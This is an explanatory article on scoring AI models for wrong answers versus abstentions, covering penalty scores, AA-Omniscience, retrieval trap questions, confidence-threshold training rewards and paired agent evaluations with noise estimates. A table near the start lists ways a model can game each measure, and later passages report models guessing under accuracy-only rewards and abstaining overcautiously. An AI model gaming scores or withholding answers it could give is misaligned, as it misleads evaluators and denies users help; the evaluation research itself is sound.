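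If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, the risk would stay near 40% at every level of coverage, and no cut-off would help. The curve therefore shows a developer whether a cut-off can reduce the risk, which is useful because moving a cut-off is much easier than teaching a model to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Plotting the curve requires a confidence figure for each answer. The evaluator can ask the model to state one, or can ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree.

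Every one of these measures can be gamed.

| Measure | How a model can look good on it | What gives the trick away |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Guess whenever unsure | The number of wrong answers |
| Coverage | Answer everything | Selective accuracy |
| Selective accuracy | Answer only the easiest questions | Coverage |
| Score with a penalty | On a hard test, abstain on everything | An always-abstain entry in the ranking |
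| Calibration error | Give wrong answers with 0% confidence | Accuracy |
| Risk-coverage curve | Add many easy questions to the test | Separate curves for easy and hard questions |

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has zero calibration error. A model that is always right and always reports 0% confidence has the largest possible error, although it never misleads anyone about the facts. A curve can also make a system look better than it is if the developer chose the cut-off after seeing the results. The developer should fix the cut-off on one set of questions and report results on another.

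### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, runs a benchmark that puts a penalty of 1 into practice. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools. Their instructions were to answer only if confident, since abstaining was better than being wrong. With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the score is

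100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The score runs from −100 to 100. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of them.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. It isn't the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right:

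i / (p + i + a).

Model A in the earlier example would have a hallucination rate of 100% because it never abstained, even though 60% of its answers were right. B's rate would be 20% and C's would be zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate of 26% in the 2025 results, but its accuracy was only 16%. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, more than it answered correctly.

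Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from September 2026 gives a more extreme case. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score at that time, at 44.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page showed the following leaders at the start of November:

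| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was second on net score with 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46. In a year, the best models have gone from scoring barely above what a model would get by withholding every answer to scoring well above it, at least at L = 1.

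Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon show the same contrast as A and B, at a much higher level. Fable's accuracy and net score imply that it got 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong. Gemini's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable leads on accuracy alone, which ignores the penalty for errors, but Gemini leads once that penalty exceeds about half a point per error. At L = 3, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

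Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index, but does not use the net score there. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. Model A would get 6 of these 15 points, B would get 9 and C would get 5. A model that always abstains earns as much as one that answers everything and gets half of it right. Reporting the two parts separately helps, but adding them with fixed weights brings back some of the problem.

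### Retrieval products and questions outside their documents

Many companies use AI products that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A customer who uploads a set of contracts usually wants the product to say so when the contracts don't contain the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three such products with a penalty of 4, which gives a threshold of 80%, but did not tell the products about the penalty.

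The test used 1,000 factual questions, each asked three times, and a collection of 1,000 documents, one gathered for each question. A check showed that 18 of the documents lacked the answer they were supposed to contain, but Do Rosario and colleagues kept the corresponding questions as a trap. They deducted 4 points for any answer to one of these questions, even a correct one, because the product could not have found that answer in the documents.

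| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Right when it answered | Answered the trap questions | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

The products gave almost equally reliable answers and differed mainly in when they answered. Gemini had the highest accuracy but answered 53 of the 54 trap attempts. It got 33 of those 53 right (62%), well below the 80% threshold, so these answers would have lost points overall even under the ordinary rule.

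CustomGPT.ai abstained 289 times on questions whose answers were in the documents, about 10% of its attempts at such questions. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no citations. Abstaining was reasonable when the search returned nothing, but the customer still didn't get an answer that was available. The score doesn't distinguish these search failures from poor judgement about when to abstain.

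The special rule for trap questions also has a large effect on the ranking. Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI's product leads at penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 9, and that CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at 9. They publish enough detail to recalculate the scores with correct answers to the trap questions counted as correct. Gemini would then lead OpenAI by 0.938 to 0.929 at a penalty of 1, and would stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai by 0.698 to 0.665 at a penalty of 9. The rule suits a law firm that needs every claim to come from its own files, but not someone who only wants the right answer.

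All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product came last of the three on the main score, and they released their records for others to check. A panel of three AI judges graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. CustomGPT.ai's product, unlike OpenAI's and Gemini's, received no explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer. The 18 trap questions were too few to show whether OpenAI or CustomGPT.ai did better on them, but the gap between Gemini and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

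### Scoring the whole spread of belief

Penalty scoring depends only on the response a model gives. Burns (2025) objects in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* that this ignores how the model spreads its belief over the other responses. In Burns's example, two models are given a multiple-choice question whose right answer is C.

| Model | A | B | C (right) | D | "I don't know" |
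|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Second model | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

If each model gives its likeliest response, both choose C and earn full marks at any penalty. But the first model puts most of its remaining belief in wrong answers, and the second puts most of it in admitting ignorance. Burns's Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) separates them. In its simplest form it is

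DCS = (probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

For the first model this gives (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19, and for the second (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 0. If an evaluator multiplies the wrong-answer term by L, the threshold for answering is again L/(1 + L).

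Burns calculated the score for six small open models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, by Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its ordinary accuracy was 0.678. Such a gap arises partly from how the measures are defined, since a model that puts 45% of its probability on the right answer and 55% on several wrong ones can count as correct for accuracy and still have a negative DCS.

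The objection is fair when the evaluator records only the most likely response. It is much weaker if the evaluator samples many responses, so that each appears about as often as its probability predicts. At L = 1, the first model would then average −0.19 and the second 0.19, so ordinary penalty scoring would give them different scores. DCS multiplies this average by one minus the probability of "I don't know", which lowers the second model's score from 0.19 to 0.12.

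DCS could also destroy the information it measures if developers trained models to maximise it. Suppose a model thinks its best answer has a probability *b* of being right. If it puts a share *m* of its output on that answer and the rest on "I don't know", its expected score is

m² × (2b − 1).

The expected score is highest at m = 1 when b is above 50% and at m = 0 when b is below 50%. The model does best by putting all its probability on one answer or abstaining completely, so its output would no longer show how sure it was. Burns acknowledges that DCS is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which reporting one's true probabilities earns the best expected score. The best strategy under DCS is the same as under a simple penalty of 1, but calculating DCS also requires the model's probability for every option, which many commercial chatbots do not provide.

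## Telling the model what an error costs

Most tests that penalize wrong answers apply the penalty afterwards, without telling the model. These tests measure the model's default caution, while tests that include the penalty in the question measure whether the model can adjust its caution to the stakes. In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues call a question that includes its scoring rule an open rubric, and one that does not a closed rubric. For a penalty of 1, the evaluator adds a line that gives the points for right and wrong answers and advises the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 50%. For a penalty of zero, the added line asks for a best guess.

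Even the zero-penalty version can change a ranking. In the 2026 SimpleQA rerun described earlier, GPT-5-mini was a few points less accurate than o4-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been behind only because it withheld answers. It was mostly right to do so, since only about one in ten of the answers it added when told to guess was correct.

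People guess more in exams than in everyday life, because they know when they are taking an exam and how it treats wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models trained and selected on closed rubrics always act as if they are taking an exam, and that stating the scoring rules would let a developer reward guessing in one setting without encouraging it in others. They want open-rubric versions of the main benchmarks rather than more special tests for hallucination, because those tests are rarely included in the leaderboards that developers compete on.

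### The experiment in Nature

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer who relies on benchmark scores would adopt a safeguard against invented answers. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at default settings. With the safeguard on, the model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. The score without the safeguard is the average over the same two answers, so neither condition can benefit from a luckier set of answers.

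They ran this first with the plain questions, then with a line added to each one stating the credit for abstaining. The thresholds were 0, 50%, 75% and 90% (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). Each cell in the table gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 (plain accuracy) | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
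| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who went by accuracy would turn it off. But the closed-rubric scores imply that it also reduces Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%. Under the open rubric, the safeguard raises Gemini's score at both penalties, from 0.71 to 0.73 at L = 0 and from 0.46 to 0.55 at L = 1. With the safeguard, the other three models also lose accuracy but score higher under the open rubric.

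The rise from 0.71 to 0.73 at L = 0 is weak evidence about abstention, because Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard there. The instructions forbid abstaining at L = 0, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The rise therefore shows that choosing between two attempts works better than making one.

At L = 1 the safeguard is the original one, but it also improves the score under the closed rubric. Penalizing errors is enough to make it worth adopting, whether or not the model is told about the penalty. Without the safeguard, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when told to guess, so much of its apparent deficit on the plain questions came from caution.

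The models did not adjust far enough, though. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had always abstained.

### Unstated thresholds and hedged answers

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the answer to be. A closed rubric with a suitable penalty for each question could even measure whether a model works out for itself how serious an error would be. They argue, however, that stating the rule removes ambiguity, whereas with a closed rubric the evaluator must decide how serious each error is, which is difficult and partly subjective. If the evaluator gets it wrong, an overconfident or overcautious model will outscore a well-judged one.

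That is a good defence of the open rubric as a test of control, but it doesn't show that the rubric predicts how a model will behave when nobody mentions a threshold. An evaluator who cares about ordinary use should also run the closed version with the same penalty. The objection matters less for a product whose developer can put the threshold in the system prompt.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) don't cover a reply such as "I would guess Canberra". They say they deliberately kept the scheme simple and would like to see benchmarks adapted to hedged language. One way around the problem is to have the model give a numerical confidence with its answer and score that number, as some of the training methods below do.

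### Whether models use the number

A model that abstains more under an open rubric may be responding to the threshold, or only to the mention of abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separated these effects in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three training stages. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

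Some of the models' decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence in their answers. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%. In the worst case, a model's decisions were inconsistent in this way on 40% of questions.

Better estimates of their own accuracy alone would not have fixed these models, because they barely used the threshold even when they only had to compare it with a stated probability. The study showed each model one of its own answers, with a stated chance of being correct (say, 70%) and the threshold, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. A model following the rule would submit that answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037.

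The *Nature* experiment shows that larger models do respond, but they don't always respond sensibly. The same study cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. An evaluator can test whether a model follows the number by asking the same questions at several thresholds, keeping the rest of the wording fixed, and counting the questions the model declines at a low threshold but answers at a higher one.

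### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Developers could try to train the skill directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The standard reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing for the same reason that scoring by accuracy alone does.

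An alternative is to use the open rubric as the reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* and called it Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each mathematics problem, they drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. The reward was the penalty score described earlier, with L = t/(1 − t).

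The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, didn't learn to adjust to the threshold in the prompt and abstained about as often at every one. It declined too many problems even at t = 0, where abstaining can never help, and often ended up less accurate than a model trained in the standard way. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on so many thresholds at once. They call the experiments preliminary, and the results they show cover only 60 training steps.

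*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. Explicit Risk Thresholding used GRPO, a common training algorithm that generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose four answers in a group of eight are right and four are wrong.

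| | Rewards (right, wrong) | Average | Standard deviation | After subtracting the average | After dividing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| L = 9 | 1, −9 | −4 | 5 | +5, −5 | +1, −1 |

The division cancels the penalty, so the model receives the same training signal at both thresholds. This happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome, and a group with one kind of outcome gives no signal. The size of the penalty affects the training signal only in groups that contain all three outcomes (right answers, wrong answers and abstentions). He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

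Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. That creates a new difficulty, because the penalty is now felt in full, and at a threshold of 99% it is 99 points. A few such groups could swamp all the others. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by (1 − t)ᵇ, which gives

- right answer: (1 − t)ᵇ
- wrong answer: −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹
- abstention: 0.

If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of (1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ × (p − t). This is positive exactly when p is above t, so b doesn't affect when the model should answer, only how much the high thresholds count in training. He and colleagues raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. When they kept it at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply. When they kept it at 1, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, so the gap between them was one point at every threshold, and the model did not learn to tell the thresholds apart.

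They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 examples and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. In their reproduction of Explicit Risk Thresholding, the results hardly changed with the threshold. Two further tests support their diagnosis. Putting the division back into RLEC made the model insensitive to the threshold again, and doubling the group size to 16 did not fix the older method. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy on the pooled questions was only slightly lower than after standard training (57.4% compared with 58.2%).

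But 81% is still well short of the requested 90%. The shortfall is largest on questions that depend on recalling facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the model knew about 5% of the answers, and its selective accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 under standard training. On AA-Omniscience the shortfall was 26 points. RLEC's average score was below zero on both, so the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. One reason may be that the training data consisted of mathematics problems and questions with accompanying passages, with no tests of recall alone.

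*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores answers with the same rule as RLEC at b = 1. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer adds 0.15 to the score and a mistake subtracts 0.85. The paper cautions that such a rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chances of success.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also leave the threshold out of training altogether, teach the model to report how sure it is, and apply a cut-off afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

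y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. A logarithmic calibration penalty doesn't always favor the most likely answer. Under that penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong would earn zero if it reported 0% confidence.

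RLCR looks quite different from the open rubric, but the two are closely related. Suppose the system gives an answer whenever q is at least t, and scores it as RLEC does at b = 1, so that it earns y − t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

qy − q²/2,

and, as He and colleagues prove, twice this amount is exactly the RLCR reward. A model trained with RLCR is therefore practising for every penalty at once, without ever reading one. Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward by the same averaging after Explicit Risk Thresholding failed.

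Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other benchmarks | Calibration error, six other benchmarks |
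|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. In a separate run on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the standard reward. On subjects outside the training data, standard training made calibration worse, while RLCR halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large.

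A confidence cut-off can work badly even when calibration error is low. Given one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the RLCR model put more confidence in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A cut-off would therefore discard many right answers along with the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues found that the benefit fades on unfamiliar material. Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained only on mathematics, had a calibration error of 0.18 on 100 very hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.56 after standard training. On SimpleQA, where it got 6% right, its error was 0.46. That was better than the untrained model's 0.82, but the model was still far too confident.

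He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR by applying an external cut-off to RLCR's stated confidence. Averaged over all thresholds, RLCR scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 versus 0.214) and RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 versus 0.236). They ran each training method only once per setting, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. RLEC allows finer control. The RLCR model reported confidence only in tenths, so moving the cut-off from 72% to 78% would change nothing, whereas the RLEC model's behaviour changed with steps of one percentage point on competition mathematics.

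He and colleagues also report that RLEC kept closer to the requested accuracy. With the smaller model, RLEC fell short by an average of 1.3 points and RLCR by 9.0. Most of that difference probably comes from their scoring rule, which counts accuracy as zero at any threshold where a model gives no answers. RLCR's shortfall is exactly 9.0 points on four of the eight benchmarks, including one where it gets 93% of questions right. The rule would produce that figure if the model never reported 90% confidence, because a 90-point shortfall at one of ten thresholds averages out to nine. Without that threshold, RLCR's shortfall on the pooled questions would be about zero. Evaluators should mark selective accuracy as undefined when a model gives no answers.

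Raising an external cut-off can never make the system answer more questions, an advantage no trained behaviour can match. But the right setting varies with the subject. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* adjusted a cut-off on the models' confidence using one set of trivia questions, then applied it to questions about less popular subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the cut-off scored worse than offering the models the words "I abstain". Developers who rely on a cut-off need to set it using questions like those their users ask.

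## Running the same tasks with and without assistance

An evaluator can delete everything from an AI agent's first attempt at a task and start it on the same task again. The agent can therefore try each task with and without help, and neither attempt affects the other. This wasn't possible with the physicians in the dermatology study described earlier, who couldn't forget a question before seeing it again.

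The evaluator runs a baseline arm without help and an assisted arm with it, and changes nothing else. The help might be a second model that interrupts when the agent seems to be going wrong, or a skill, which is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that goes into the agent's context. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the task, files, model, surrounding software and grading program the same in each pair of runs and varied only the skill.

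Even the same grader can score correct answers differently in the two arms. In one spreadsheet task from *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026), the agent wrote a correct formula both with and without a skill in its context, but the formula it wrote with the skill used a function that the grading program could not calculate. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 apparent losses on their spreadsheet tasks to faults of this kind. Evaluators should read a sample of the tasks whose results changed before they trust the counts.

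### Gains, regressions and the break-even point

If the agent attempts each task once in each arm, every task has one of four results. Suppose there are 200 tasks.

| | Passed with assistance | Failed with assistance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed alone | 108 | 12 regressions | 120 |
| Failed alone | 20 gains | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

A gain is a task that the agent failed alone and passed with assistance, and a regression is the reverse. The net effect is the number of gains minus the number of regressions. Here it is 8 tasks, which raises the success rate from 60% to 64%.

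Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use three rates from this table to predict when assistance will help:

- the baseline failure rate f, the share of tasks the agent fails alone: 80/200 = 0.40
- the recovery rate r, gains as a share of baseline failures: 20/80 = 0.25
- the disruption rate d, regressions as a share of baseline passes: 12/120 = 0.10.

Out of N tasks, the agent fails fN alone, and assistance rescues a share r of them. It passes (1 − f)N alone, and assistance spoils a share d of those. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives

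change in success = f·r − (1 − f)·d.

In the example this is 0.40 × 0.25 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.04, or four points. Assistance pays when f·r is greater than (1 − f)·d. Adding f·d to both sides gives f(r + d) > d, so the condition is

f > d / (r + d).

Here the break-even failure rate is 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. If r and d stayed the same, an agent that failed 20% of its tasks would lose three percentage points from this assistance, and one that failed 60% would gain eleven. But r and d may well change with task difficulty, so an evaluator should estimate them on tasks like those the agent will face. If the agent never fails alone, r is undefined, and if it never passes alone, d is undefined.

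Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the model Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time alone. Adding a critic that undid suspicious actions turned about 12% of the failures into passes and about 56% of the passes into failures. At those rates, the critic helps if the model alone fails more than about 82% of the time. It therefore helped in the pilot, because the model had few passes to lose. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best-supported result was a gain of 2.8 points, from a version that added a warning.

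They also advise deploying only if f exceeds the break-even point by a safety margin, and that margin should be generous. The pilot's rates are consistent with 16 baseline passes in 150 attempts, with the critic spoiling nine of those passes. Nine out of 16 is compatible with a true disruption rate between about 33% and 77%, and this uncertainty alone could put the break-even point between about 73% and 87%.

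### Testing the net effect

In the 200-task example, 168 tasks had the same result in both arms, so they don't show whether assistance helps or hurts. McNemar's test uses only the 32 that changed. If assistance made no difference overall, each changed task would be equally likely to be a gain or a regression. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 32 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12, in either direction.

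The answer, called the p-value, is about 0.2. So if assistance had no net effect, a split this uneven would turn up about one time in five. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance, and this one is well above that.

The assistance may still be useful. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success runs from about −1.5 to +9.5 points, which includes a substantial benefit as well as a small loss. With 600 tasks and the same proportions, there would be 60 gains and 36 regressions, and the p-value would be about 0.02.

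McNemar's test also can't show whether the individual regressions are real. Assistance that reliably fixed 100 tasks and reliably broke another 100 would give a p-value of 1, because the gains and regressions would balance. And the test could give a very low p-value in favour of assistance even if assistance seriously harmed performance on a minority of tasks.

### Regressions that happen by chance

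An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next when nothing has changed. Suppose it has a probability q of passing a task in either arm, because the assistance makes no difference. It will pass alone and then fail with assistance with probability

q(1 − q).

If assistance has no effect and the agent passes a task with probability q on each independent run, the probability of an apparent regression is q(1 − q), and the probability of an apparent gain is the same. Both are zero for tasks the agent always passes or always fails, 9% when q is 0.9 or 0.1, and 25% when q is 0.5.

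The table shows how 200 tasks might turn out with useless assistance if the agent's result is certain on 160 of them and it has an even chance of success on the other 40.

| Tasks | Chance of passing, either arm | Expected baseline passes | Expected gains | Expected regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **200** | | **120** | **10** | **10** |

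The earlier example has the same baseline of 120 passes. If its agent behaved like this one, chance alone would account for 10 of its 12 regressions. Reporting all 12 tasks as harmed would therefore overstate the harm, and counting only the 20 gains would overstate the benefit in the same way. The net effect doesn't have this bias, because chance adds equally to both counts on average.

Chance also inflates r and d. In the table, useless assistance would appear to have a recovery rate of 12.5% and a disruption rate of 8.3%.

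These numbers are plausible. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. Across their 12 settings, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model always pick the most likely next word. In one pair of runs, an agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged slightly in wording, and only one of the runs went on to fix the fault.

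An evaluator can estimate the number of chance regressions from the spread of the scores. For a fixed set of tasks, the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of q(1 − q) divided by the number of tasks. One agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, had an average score of 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies an average q(1 − q) of roughly 0.11. If an evaluator compared this agent with itself, using one run in each arm, about 56 tasks would look like regressions and 56 like gains. The agent passes only about 172 tasks per run, so it would seem to lose a third of them.

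Random variation in results differs a good deal between agents and tasks, so an evaluator has to measure it for the agent and tasks at hand. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times each on 150 short tasks that required the right tool call. At temperature zero, no model changed its result on more than 2.7% of the tasks.

### Repeating the runs

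The simplest check for noise is to run the baseline twice and compare the results. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, did this on 128 tasks, with four attempts at each task per session. The baseline passed 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. Across all eight attempts at each task, it failed 83 tasks every time, passed 10 every time, and had mixed results on 35. The paper's noise estimate implies that a comparison with one attempt per task in each arm would show about seven regressions by chance, when the agent passes only about 25 tasks.

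Subtracting the chance regressions from the observed ones gives a rough estimate of the real harm, but the estimate can be too low. Suppose assistance lowers a task's chance of passing from 50% to zero. The probability of an apparent regression rises from 25% to 50%, and the probability of an apparent gain falls from 25% to zero. The extra regressions account for only half of the damage, and the missing gains account for the rest, so the evaluator needs to compare both counts with the baseline's.

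To find out which tasks got worse with assistance, the evaluator has to rerun both arms and leave out the original results. The tasks that regressed in the first run were singled out partly because the baseline happened to succeed on them. If the evaluator reran only the assisted arm, a task with an even chance of success in both arms would fail half the time and appear to confirm the harm.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared successive OpenAI models using a thorough method that would also work for comparing results with and without assistance. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the change was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. To check for false positives, they shuffled the model labels on each question's results 1,000 times and repeated the analysis,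 and they found none.

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, while performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%. Repeating each question can therefore identify real regressions. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which comparing only one answer per question from each model missed 42% of the reliably changed questions and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

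Fifty runs per task would be very expensive for agents that work for hours. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the average changed, fewer are enough. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, given a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points:

| True change in success | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
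| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses fewer runs. It ran each baseline three times to estimate the noise, then ran most of its proposed improvements once and compared the results against that estimate. This assumes that the improvements don't make the agent more erratic. A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise, so the method suits large effects better than borderline ones.

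Repeating runs can't make up for having too few tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first kind. Using the same questions in both arms reduces the second, because a hard question is usually hard in both. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models would have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if they were tested on different questions, by 8 points if they were tested on the same questions, and by 2 to 4 points if repeated answers to those same questions were also averaged.

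### What a placebo arm adds

Assistance usually changes more than one thing. A skill gives an agent new advice but also makes its prompt longer. A critic's warning interrupts the agent regardless of its content. Even trivial changes to a prompt can alter results. When Chen and colleagues reworded requests without changing their meaning, average scores changed by at most about two points. But their figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash imply that any two wordings gave different results on about 3% to 4% of attempts, compared with about 1% for two runs with the same wording.

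A placebo arm adds as much text or as many interruptions as the assisted arm, but without useful content. Comparing it with the baseline measures the effect of the extra text or interruptions, and comparing it with the assisted arm measures the effect of the content.

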